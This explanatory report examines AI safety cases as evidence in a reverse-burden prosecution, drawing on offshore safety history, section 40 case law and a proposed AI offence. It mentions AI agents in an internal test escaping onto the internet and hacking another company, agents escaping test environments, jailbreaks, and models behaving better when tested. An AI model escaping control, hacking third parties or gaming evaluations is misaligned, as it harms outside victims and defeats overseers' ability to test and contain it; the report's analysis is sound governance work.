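# Safety cases as evidence that an AI developer took reasonable precautions

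## What a safety case is, and what it means to bear the burden of proof

A safety case is a document that argues, step by step and from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British companies have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways, and an offshore operator cannot legally run a platform without one. More recently, AI developers, governments and academics have become interested in safety cases for artificial intelligence.

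Suppose an AI developer writes a safety case for a new model and decides to release the model based on it. Eight months later the model causes serious harm, and prosecutors charge the company under a law that requires it to prove that it took reasonable precautions. The company offers its safety case as evidence. Whether that could persuade the court depends on what a safety case can show, what the company has to prove, and to what standard.

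### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective is something that must be true for the system to count as safe enough, such as a certain risk staying below a threshold. The argument connects the evidence to the objective, usually through smaller claims that each need their own support. Evidence can be test results, expert reports or records of past operation. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running.

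Here is a small invented example, for an AI system that suggests painkiller doses to hospital nurses.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective (the main claim) | The system will not lead a nurse to give an adult patient more than the maximum safe dose. |
| Argument | A separate, simple program compares every suggested dose with the pharmacy's limit and blocks anything higher. No suggestion reaches a nurse by another route. An overdose would therefore need a bad suggestion and a failure of the checking program together. |
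| Evidence | Engineers fed the checking program 20,000 doses, 4,000 of them over the limit, and it blocked all 4,000. A reviewer read the code and found no route around the program. |
| Scope | Adult wards, the current software version and the current table of limits. |

The 4,000 blocked doses would prove little if some suggestions could reach a nurse without passing through the checking program, and only the argument, supported by the code review, rules that out. The result also would not apply to a children's ward, where the safe limits are lower and nobody ran the test.

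A safety case for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems, is broader and less precise. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. Its objective is to show that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, which they define as a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. Experts set red lines for dangerous capabilities, and tests must then show that the model stays below them. The sketch allows for about a year of expected gains from better prompting and software tools, and for some further training, after which the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

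Developers and regulators produce several other documents that resemble safety cases. One is the risk assessment, which identifies what could go wrong and estimates how likely and how bad it would be. A safety case normally contains a risk assessment, but must also include an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable and the estimates are credible. *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment & Preparation of Offshore Safety Cases* (Wendes, 1992) describes how easily this argument is omitted. While preparing safety cases for BP's North Sea platforms, Wendes found that risk figures could look so authoritative that people forgot the assumptions behind them.

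A test report is narrower still. It records what the testers did and what happened, but not whether the tests were the right ones or the results were good enough. Buhl and colleagues make the related point that "we tested the system with the best available techniques" is a statement about process, whereas a safety case must ultimately support a statement about outcomes.

A company that writes a safety case has to choose its own arguments, whereas a certificate of compliance records an inspector's finding that a product meets a standard somebody else wrote. Professor Nancy Leveson, a critic of safety cases, has objected that a legal requirement to write one is itself a prescriptive rule. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that this is true only in a narrow sense, because the duty holder (the organisation legally responsible for the case) decides on its contents and arguments, subject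 to the regulator's scrutiny. In court, a company with a certificate can point to another body's judgement, while a company with a safety case is relying on its own reasoning and has to answer for any gaps in it.

### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted them in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. The thinking was that a regulator could set the goals, but the people who built and ran a dangerous system knew best how to meet them, especially where technology changed faster than detailed rules could.

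Chemical plants came next. An explosion at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 workers, and two years later a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin. A European directive followed, and in 1984 Britain made regulations requiring operators of major-hazard sites on land to submit safety reports. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, notes that these regulations did not extend to the North Sea. Barrell ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

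On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of the Piper Alpha oil platform started a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented Cullen's findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control, and found that senior managers at the operator, Occidental, were too easily satisfied that the platform was safe. Government inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies, and Occidental had already been successfully prosecuted over some of them. But the inspections had not sufficiently examined how the company managed safety.

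The first of Cullen's 106 recommendations, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should require each operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The case had to cover the company's safety management system (the organisation and procedures by which it controls risk), the control of major hazards, and the means of refuge and escape. The government accepted the report in full, and new regulations gave existing platforms until 30 November 1995 to comply. After that date, according to HSE, operating an installation in British waters would be unlawful unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

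Acceptance was a change from the rules on land. Barrell explained that onshore reports only had to give certain information, while an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate and that the operator had reduced the risks to the lowest level reasonably practicable. Safety cases also spread to railways after fatal accidents in the late 1980s, and to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

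It is harder to say whether safety cases make anything safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they look sensible, not because there is conclusive evidence that they work. Buhl and colleagues add that practitioners mostly believe in them. A court would therefore have little reason to be impressed that a developer had written a safety case, and would have to look at what was in it.

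### Who has to prove what

In an English criminal trial, the prosecution must normally prove its whole case. Under the model directions in the Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), a handbook for trial judges, jurors may convict only if they are "sure" of guilt, which means the same as "beyond reasonable doubt". *Are you sure?* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2026) reports survey evidence of a serious risk that jurors take "sure" to mean "absolutely certain", which would be a higher standard.

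Parliament can instead make the accused prove a specific matter, which lawyers call a reverse burden. The accused then bears a legal burden and must persuade the court that the matter is more likely than not to be true, a standard known as the balance of probabilities. An evidential burden is much lighter, because the accused only has to produce enough evidence to raise the matter. The prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

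Suppose a cook walking home from work with a kitchen knife in a bag gets into a fight, and the police charge the cook with carrying a blade in public and with assault. On the knife charge, the cook bears a legal burden. Police Professional's *Reversing the burden of proof* explains that once the prosecution has proved possession in a public place, the accused must show good reason or legal authority on the balance of probabilities. On the assault charge, the cook claims self-defence, which carries only an evidential burden. According to the Judicial College, there must be some actual evidence of self-defence, and a defence advocate's assertion is not enough. The prosecution must then make the jury sure that the cook was not acting in self-defence.

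Suppose the jury thinks each of the cook's explanations is as likely to be true as false. The cook is then guilty of carrying the knife but not guilty of the assault. Lord Steyn addressed this difference in a 2001 House of Lords judgment, extracted in HSE's *Proving the offence*. He considered that a legal burden on the accused interferes with the presumption of innocence far more than an evidential burden does. Australian federal law also separates the two. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), the federal Criminal Code requires an accused with an evidential burden only to point to evidence that suggests a "reasonable possibility".

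British safety law has contained a reverse burden for half a century. Many of its duties require a company to do something "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means the company must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a company accused of breaching such a duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal has held that this is a legal burden.

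HSE nevertheless advises its prosecutors to bring evidence on the same point, showing what further measures the defendant could reasonably have taken. It advises them to do this before the prosecution case closes, since they may not get another chance. A company on trial will therefore usually be answering specific suggestions about what more it could have done.

### Failure-to-prevent offences

Some newer offences, known as failure-to-prevent offences, apply a reverse burden to a company's procedures. If a specified wrong occurs, the organisation is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable or adequate procedures to prevent it. The British model is section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, on commercial organisations' failure to prevent bribery. It came into force in July 2011 and was the first of a series, according to the law firm Spencer West.

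The prosecution must first prove that a person associated with the company bribed somebody, intending to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for the company. It does not need to have prosecuted that person or to prove that the company's directors knew about the bribe. Once the prosecution has proved the bribe and the intent, the company is guilty unless it proves that it "had in place adequate procedures" designed to prevent associated persons from bribing.

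A company needs this defence only when its procedures have failed to prevent a bribe, so the court has to decide whether they were adequate despite that failure. A proposed AI offence would follow the same pattern, with serious harm from an AI system in place of the bribe. A developer would naturally use its safety case to show what precautions it had taken.

### A document written for a different decision

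Engineers and regulators designed safety cases to inform a decision to operate, not to defend against a prosecution. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, a developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and it then goes to whoever decides whether to build, license or release the system. Barrell gave a similar reason for the offshore deadlines, which required operators to submit their cases early enough to discuss them with the regulator "before irrevocable decisions are taken".

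Accounts differ on who the main reader of a safety case is. Cullen's report, in a passage that Wendes quotes, treated the safety case as mainly a way for a company to assure itself that its operations were safe, and only secondarily as a demonstration to the regulator. *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case* (Conlin, Brabazon and Lee, 2003) treated the regulator as the main reader. Neither account includes a criminal court among the readers.

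The intended reader of a safety case affects how it is written. Wendes found Cullen's order of priorities difficult to keep, because BP had to guess at regulations that did not yet exist and shape its studies to fit them. A developer that expects a prosecution may be similarly tempted to choose wording that its lawyers can defend instead of searching frankly for weaknesses, which is what makes the exercise useful. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had reviewed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, argued that safety cases should be an aid to thinking and not an end in themselves.

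The safety case suits a reverse burden well in one respect, because its author already has to persuade reviewers who are supposed to presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Barrell told offshore operators in 1992 that they still bore the burden of proving they had taken all reasonably practicable measures.

The author has to prove something different, though. The AI sketch by Buhl and colleagues argues that a risk is below a fixed number, while a court would ask whether the company took the precautions it reasonably could. A system can meet a numerical target even if its developer ignores a cheap and obvious safeguard.

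The court also assesses the risk estimate after the harm has happened. Suppose that, before release, reviewers were 99 per cent confident that the yearly risk of catastrophe was one in ten million, and allowed a 1 per cent chance that it was one in a thousand. If a catastrophe then occurs within the year, the pessimistic figure becomes about a hundred times more likely than the optimistic one (0.01 × 0.001 against 0.99 × 0.0000001). The developer will struggle to persuade anyone that its main claim was true. It would do better to argue that both the claim and its precautions were reasonable given what it knew at the time.

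## What the developer would have to prove

No AI offence modelled on the bribery offence exists yet, but *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) sets out how one could work. Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, had earlier led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia. The article appeared in August 2026, the month after AI agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped onto the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

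### The proposed offence

The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, but not that the system knew or intended anything. Slabe suggests no threshold, although the choice would largely decide how often prosecutors could use the offence. A threshold of one death would cover many more incidents than a threshold of a hundred.

Slabe's outline of the offence requires the system to have "caused" the harm, but later in the article it is enough that the system materially contributed to it. Suppose a terrorist follows a model's instructions for making a poison and kills people with it. The model contributed to the deaths, but a defence lawyer would argue that the terrorist caused them.

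The prosecution would also have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include a company's internal use of a system as well as its public release, so the offence could cover an incident like OpenAI's. A developer would therefore need its safety case before its own engineers started using the model, because a case finished just before a public launch would not cover the earlier months of internal use. A hospital that only bought the model could not be a defendant, because it did not develop it.

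Once the prosecution had proved both elements, the company would be guilty unless it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. The word "prove" matters because it normally creates a legal burden, according to *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), an options paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. Courts often read "show" as creating only an evidential burden.

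Slabe considered two other ways of holding developers responsible, and a safety case would do little to help the defence under either. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat a company's AI system like an employee, so whatever the system did would count as the company's own act, however good the company's safeguards were. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would make developers pay for the damage their systems cause even if they had been careful, as the law already does for people who keep wild animals. Slabe has some sympathy for Weil's approach in civil law, but thinks that in criminal law, convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. Slabe describes the proposed offence as, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed.

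### What current law lacks

To convict a company of a serious crime, prosecutors usually have to show that a person had a guilty mind. In the United States, a company is liable for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. English law is narrower, and the offender generally has to be a senior manager acting within the scope of their authority. Slabe argues that an AI system is neither an employee nor a manager, so if it does something that would be a crime for a person, nobody may be criminally liable.

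Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explained that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the US Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not rely on the statute in its present form for such a case. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, disagreed in part, arguing that the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its agents could behave that way, but that no company could say so after a second, third or fourth incident.

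Some prosecutors are trying to use existing law anyway. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Florida issued criminal subpoenas to OpenAI over information its chatbot had given the attacker in a mass shooting at Florida State University. Civil claims are also possible, but only if a victim wants to bring one. Hugging Face, for example, formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing.

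### Bills in Washington and Westminster

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap for hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that on 29 September Hawley announced plans to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He chaired a hearing on the subject the next day, and on 1 October the two senators announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. In the headline of his press release, which Targeted News Service carried, Murphy promised to make developers put safety first "or Face Prison Time".

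The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bill's terms. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack. That is a lower standard than the reckless design Hawley had described, since a developer can fail to provide reasonable safeguards through carelessness alone. An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable only if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

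On those terms, the lack of reasonable safeguards is part of the offence, so under ordinary criminal procedure the prosecution would have to prove it. A developer could use its safety case to raise a doubt, but would not have to prove that its safeguards were reasonable.

Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported that they had announced plans to do so. Either way, its prospects look uncertain. At the hearing, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans stayed close to President Trump's position that the country must keep up with China. The administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

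Stanciuc also described a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so even a perfect safety case would not protect them from liability. An earlier bill from Senator Josh Hawley, the GUARD Act of October 2025, would create crimes for companies whose AI products for minors solicit or produce sexual content, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025).

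Britain's House of Lords voted on 18 March 2026 to add chatbot offences to the Crime and Policing Bill. According to a June summary by the law firm RPC, the amendments would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. For adult users, this means content promoting terrorism, violence, or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, the list is longer, and includes pornography and encouragement of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison.

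The amendments would require companies to assess and deal with risks before making a chatbot available in the UK. This duty does not by itself require an accused company to prove that it acted well enough. RPC expected the government to oppose the amendments in the House of Commons because ministers would rather extend the Online Safety Act 2023 to AI services. The measure's status is unclear from RPC's note, where RPC calls it an Act but describes the Commons stage as still to come. Britain already has a narrower offence in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which punishes companies that give false safety information about self-driving vehicles.

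### Three ways to word the defence

None of these bills settles how Parliament or Congress would word a defence for AI developers. British law has three models for such a defence, and a developer with the same safety case could succeed under one and fail under another.

Slabe took the structure of the offence from section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation has a defence if it proves either that it had fraud prevention procedures that were reasonable in all the circumstances, or that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any. The court looks at the procedures as a whole, so a company can succeed even if it left out a measure that would have helped.

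A second wording is common in British consumer law, where a trader must prove that it took "all reasonable precautions" and exercised "all due diligence". The best-known case is *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971. A Tesco shop charged more for washing powder than its poster advertised, because the manager had failed to check the shelves. The Lords acquitted Tesco because it had set up a proper system of supervision and done what it could to make the system work. They did not treat the manager's failure as the company's. Precautions and diligence are separate requirements, so a company that designs a good system but never checks whether staff follow it has met only the first.

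The word "all" makes this second wording stricter than section 199, because the defence fails if the developer missed even one reasonable precaution. Slabe uses "all" inconsistently. The formal outline of the AI offence has "reasonable precautions" and "due diligence" without "all", while a later passage would require the developer to prove that it took "all reasonable care".

The third wording comes from workplace safety law. Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the accused to prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was ...". Courts interpret "reasonably practicable" using *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a civil case about a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed. The case established the test of gross disproportion, under which a mine owner could omit a precaution only if the money, time and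 trouble it required were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Suppose a developer estimates a 1 per cent chance each year that its coding agent will cause £200 million of damage, which is an expected loss of £2 million a year. A second monitoring system would halve the chance and so save £1 million a year on average, but would cost £1.5 million a year to run. The cost exceeds the benefit, but not grossly, so under section 40 the developer should probably install the monitor. If the monitor cost £100 million a year, the developer could safely refuse. *Edwards* gives no ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

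| Wording | What the company must prove | If it left out one reasonable precaution | The £1.5 million monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable procedures" (section 199) | Its procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances | It can still succeed | Probably optional |
| "All reasonable precautions and all due diligence" | It took every reasonable precaution and made sure they worked | It fails | Open to argument |
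| "Not reasonably practicable to do more" (section 40) | Any further precaution would have cost grossly more than it was worth | It fails | Probably required |

Section 40 is therefore the hardest to satisfy. A jury that has just heard how people died may not distinguish the three wordings so finely, but the differences affect what a developer should write down. Under section 199 it can describe a sensible process, while under section 40 it also needs to address each further precaution that somebody might suggest.

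### What the prosecution proves before the burden moves

Three appeals on section 40 show how such a burden works at trial. In *R v Davies* (2002), the defendant owned a plant hire firm, and a reversing digger had crushed and killed his self-employed subcontractor. The trial judge told the jury that Davies had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction.

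The case note *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* quotes the court's explanation that the prosecution must first prove that the defendant owed a duty to the person affected and that the safety standard was breached, for example because the work exposed that person to a risk. The court added that proving this "is not a formality", since the cause of an accident may be unknown or disputed. The defendant does not have to prove anything until the prosecution has done this, and may then show in any way it likes that it did what was reasonably practicable.

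Six years later the House of Lords made the prosecution's task easier in *R v Chargot*. A worker had died in January 2003 while driving a dumper truck on a farm, and investigators never established exactly why the accident happened. The defendants argued that the prosecution had to identify what each of them had done wrong. According to Casemine's summary of the judgment, *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*, the Lords held that the prosecution only had to prove a material risk, not a trivial or fanciful one. The burden then moved to the defendants, who could not show that further precautions were impracticable.

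Under Slabe's offence, the prosecution would have more to prove at this stage, because it would have to prove serious harm and connect that harm to the company's system. But if courts followed *Chargot* on everything else, prosecutors would not need to explain why the model behaved as it did or name the missing safeguard, so a developer could not win simply by pointing out that nobody understands what went wrong inside the model.

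### Why the burden moves

The Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) summarises the reasons the judges in *Davies* gave for making the defendant prove the rest. Employers choose to go into business, usually for profit, and they accept the controls on a regulated field when they enter it. They know what they did and why, so they should not find the facts hard to prove. In the most complicated cases, the defendant might have the only relevant expertise, and a prosecutor without it could struggle to show what the defendant should have done. The judges wanted trials to concentrate on what the defendant did or ought to have done, not on the enforcing authority's suggestions. Davies also could not go to prison for the offence.

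The argument about expertise is even stronger for AI. A frontier developer has the model, the test records and most of the people who know how to interpret them, while a public prosecutor may have none of these. The argument about knowledge is only partly convincing. A developer knows which precautions it took and which it rejected, but may not know why its model did something harmful or whether another safeguard would have stopped it. The argument about accepting regulation is weaker still where nobody regulates frontier models, although a new statute could change that.

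### Convicting someone who may be innocent

The main objection to section 40 is that it allows a jury to convict despite doubting the defendant's guilt. Jurors who think there is a 40 per cent chance that a company did everything reasonably practicable must still convict it. The judges in *Davies* acknowledged this. They held that the state must justify such an inroad into the presumption of innocence and make it no greater than necessary. On balance, they found section 40 justified.

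*AH Ltd* was the fullest attempt to reopen the question. In 2015 a nursing home resident died of burns after two carers bathed her in scalding water. The bath's temperature-control valve was the wrong kind, was defective and had not been serviced. Before the trial, the company that ran the home and one of its directors asked the court to rule that section 40 created only an evidential burden.

Their lawyers argued that reasonable practicability is part of the offence itself, since the duty is only to do what is reasonably practicable. On that view, section 40 makes the accused disprove an element of the crime rather than offering them a defence. They also disputed that people accused of regulatory offences deserve less protection than people accused of "true" crimes, and pointed out that HSE has wide powers to investigate and that both sides normally call experts. Prosecutors bring dangerous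 driving cases without a reverse burden, although 160,597 people were injured on the roads in 2018. The director, unlike Davies, could go to prison, because in 2008 Parliament had introduced sentences of up to two years.

The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, mainly because it was bound by the House of Lords' approval of *Davies* in *Chargot*. In *Chargot*, Lord Hope had considered the increased penalties and still found the burden proportionate, given the purpose of the legislation. The Court of Appeal called the trial judge's ruling "unarguably correct", but did not work through the objections one by one. Section 40 is secure for now because of precedent, but the argument that it is unfair to convict people despite a reasonable doubt has not been fully answered.

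British courts could not simply apply that precedent to a new AI offence; they would have to decide afresh whether its reverse burden was proportionate. Slabe wants a conviction to condemn the company publicly, and that could count against the reverse burden. The more condemnation a conviction carries, the less the offence resembles the regulatory offence in *Davies*, and the harder it is to justify convicting a defendant who may be innocent. Prison sentences for executives would make the reverse burden even harder to justify. It would be much easier to defend if it applied only to companies, with fines and court-ordered reforms as the penalties.

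### Foresight and hindsight

A developer accused after a disaster will want to argue that nobody could have expected it. British courts have gradually accepted that foreseeability is relevant. In *R v HTM* (2006), two workers for a traffic management company died when equipment they were moving touched high-voltage overhead cables. The company wanted to show that it had trained and instructed them, and that it could not have foreseen what they did.

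HSE argued that foreseeability was irrelevant to the charge. The Court of Appeal disagreed, for reasons the law firm CMS explains in its note on the case, *Health and Safety at Work Act*. The test from *Edwards* requires the jury to weigh the risk against the effort and expense of removing it. The size of a risk depends partly on how likely it is, so a defendant must be allowed to bring evidence of that likelihood. After the ruling, a jury still had to decide whether HTM had done enough.

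The ruling makes an AI developer's pre-release tests relevant even if their results turned out to be wrong. If a developer ran 10,000 trials of an agent in a sealed test environment and the agent never tried to escape, a jury should hear about that when deciding whether a stronger barrier was reasonably practicable. Kajunju's argument about repeated incidents also applies to AI developers. Once agents at several companies had escaped from their tests, a developer would find it much harder to call the next escape unlikely, and a precaution that had looked excessive might look obvious within a few months.

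The Supreme Court dealt with changing knowledge in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a civil claim by textile workers who had lost hearing in noisy factories. Most employers had relied on an official 1972 code that set the limit at 90 decibels. Scientists later understood that lower levels also damaged hearing. The court held, by three votes to two, that whether a workplace was "safe" depended on the standards of the time, so an ordinary employer that had followed the code was not to blame for failing to do more sooner.

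However, the trial judge in *Baker* had treated two larger companies more strictly because they understood the danger better than the rest of the industry. A frontier AI developer would probably be in their position. It may know from unpublished experiments that a common safeguard does not work well, and it could not then rely on its competitors' use of the same safeguard.

*Edwards* also protects defendants from hindsight, because the mine owner has to weigh risk against cost before the accident, and the court judges the result as of that time. A developer that did this before release can show the jury its reasoning, while one that did it only after the police began investigating has to persuade the jury that it would have reached the same answer earlier.

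### Australia gives the burden back

New South Wales once had a rule similar to section 40, and it worked badly. State law required employers to ensure their workers' safety unless they could prove that it was not reasonably practicable to comply. Graeme Kirk was a director of a company that owned a farm. He had no farming experience and left the work to an experienced manager, Graham Palmer, who died in 2001 when an all-terrain vehicle overturned on a steep slope. The state's industrial court convicted both Kirk and the company.

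In *Kirk v Industrial Court of New South Wales* (2010), the High Court of Australia quashed the convictions. The charges had not identified what the company should have done to prevent the accident. Without that, the High Court reasoned, the defendants could not know what they had to answer, and the company would in effect have to show that every conceivable precaution was impracticable. The prosecution therefore had to specify the missing measure, although the House of Lords had excused British prosecutors from doing so in *Chargot* just over a year earlier.

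Australia then went further with its model work health and safety laws, which New South Wales and Queensland brought into force in January 2012. Under these laws, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant failed to do what was reasonably practicable. Australian regulators have continued to win convictions, which suggests that the judges in *Davies* overestimated how much prosecutors need a reverse burden in ordinary workplace cases. But a frontier model is much harder to investigate than a vehicle on a slope, so the argument that only the defendant has the expertise may be sound for AI even if it was always weak for farms.

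If an AI offence adopted only the rule in *Kirk* and left the legal burden on the developer, much of the unfairness would disappear. A prosecutor might allege, for example, that the developer should have cut its test computers off from the internet. The developer would then have to prove that doing so was not reasonably practicable, but would not have to guess at everything else it might have done. HSE already advises its prosecutors to bring evidence of the further measures a defendant could have taken, which moves British trials some way in that direction.

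### Safe enough, or as much as could reasonably be done

A safety case argues that a system is safe enough. A jury applying any of the three defences would instead judge the company's precautions, and under section 40 it would ask whether the company should have done more.

Suppose somebody using the invented hospital system that suggests painkiller doses types a wrong figure into the pharmacy's table of dose limits. The separate program that blocks doses above the limit lets an overdose through, and a patient dies. The prosecution calls an engineer, who testifies that a second check against the manufacturer's published maximum would have taken a week to build. The safety case doesn't mention a second check because its argument seemed complete without one. Its author had to show that the existing safeguards were sufficient, and had no reason to list safeguards the company had rejected or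 what they would have cost.

The mismatch can also help a developer, which has a defence if it can prove that the second check was not reasonably practicable when it released the system, even if the main claim of its safety case turned out to be false. But the words "in fact done" in section 40 mean that the developer must prove what it actually did. A safety case that describes a checking program running on every ward is no defence if staff had switched the program off. Offshore operators have a separate legal duty to follow their safety cases for much the same reason.

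## Writing a safety case that answers the court's question

In the hospital example, the author of the safety case left out a second dose check because nothing in the argument called for one. A developer that expects to bear the burden of proof needs a way of drafting that exposes such gaps before release. Offshore regulators and AI researchers have between them described nearly all of it:

1. Fix the version of the system and the uses that the case covers.
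2. Name the harms the system could cause.
3. Set the acceptable level of risk and justify it.
4. Break the main claim into smaller claims that evidence can support.
5. List the defeaters, meaning specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient, and answer each one.
6. Record each further precaution the company considered, and why it adopted or rejected it.
7. State what would withdraw the case.
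8. Sign and date it.

The record of further precautions matters most to a company on trial, because it is the only part of the safety case that deals directly with what else the company could have done.

### Scope and harms

Buhl and colleagues say the scope should cover not only users and safeguards but also how the developer trained the system and which later changes the safety case still covers. It can also set an expiry date and exclude certain uses. A precise scope matters in court because a charge will concern one version of the system on one day. If the developer retrained the model in June, a safety case for the March version may prove very little about the retrained model.

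A developer that excludes a use should also explain how it will prevent that use. A line in the terms of service forbidding medical diagnosis is a weak precaution if thousands of users ask for diagnoses anyway. Nobody can assess every possible use of a general-purpose model. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers of more capable models may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead of for general release.

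The scope also has to match how people actually work. Habli and colleagues give the example of drips in intensive care. The standard procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse starts a drip, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to start it and then write the prescription afterwards. An AI system that required the prescription first could delay treatment, and a developer that had read only the standard procedure would not see the danger.

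The example comes from their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, a template for AI safety cases. "Balanced" means weighing safety openly against values such as privacy and fairness. "Integrated" means connecting claims about the AI model to claims about the software, staff and organisation around it. "Grounded" means relying on established safety engineering, which starts from a list of hazards. In the template, arguments about the model support an argument about the whole system, which supports an argument that the benefits and risks fall fairly on the people affected.

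Habli and colleagues use the example of a satellite that detects wildfires with AI to show how engineers can turn a named hazard into testable requirements. One hazard was that the emergency services might miss a fire, so the engineers required the system to detect 95 per cent of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures, locate each within 200 metres and raise the alarm within three hours of the fire's start. Another was that a false alarm might send crews to the wrong place, so they capped false alarms at 52 a month, the existing service's average.

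The harms from a frontier model are harder to list. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise researchers who count only catastrophes, which one influential framework defines as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model that sometimes pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches billions. If the statute sets the threshold at ten deaths, a safety case that considers only events killing at least 1,000 people will not help a developer prosecuted because its model killed twelve.

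### The acceptable level of risk

Other industries commonly divide risk into three bands, according to Buhl and colleagues. Operators must never accept risk in the highest band, need not reduce risk in the lowest, and must make risk in the middle band as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A developer could instead set a comparative limit, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver, or limit a dangerous capability as a proxy for the risk.

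Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, company-wide policies that set capability limits and the safeguards required above them. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must both show that the company followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. A jury has particular reason to want that explanation because the defendant wrote the framework.

Feakins and colleagues point out that other industries can take their detailed safety requirements from established standards, while frontier AI has no comparable standards. A developer that chooses a risk limit of one in ten million a year rather than one in a hundred thousand therefore has to justify that choice itself.

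### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

Buhl and colleagues describe several strategies for supporting the main claim about a frontier model. These are the main ones.

| Argument | What the developer must show | A defeater it must answer |
|---|---|---|
| The system lacks the capability to cause the harm ("inability") | The harm requires an ability the model does not have, and the tests would have found that ability if it were there | Better prompting or software tools bring out the ability after release |
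| Safeguards prevent the harm ("control") | The safeguards work even when the model or a user tries to get around them | Somebody finds a new jailbreak, a way of making the model ignore its restrictions |
| The system would not attempt the harm ("trustworthiness") | The model behaves as well in real use as it does in tests | The model recognises tests and behaves better during them |

A safety case could rely on deference, in which other AI systems verify that the model is safe. The developer would then need a separate argument that those systems deserve trust.

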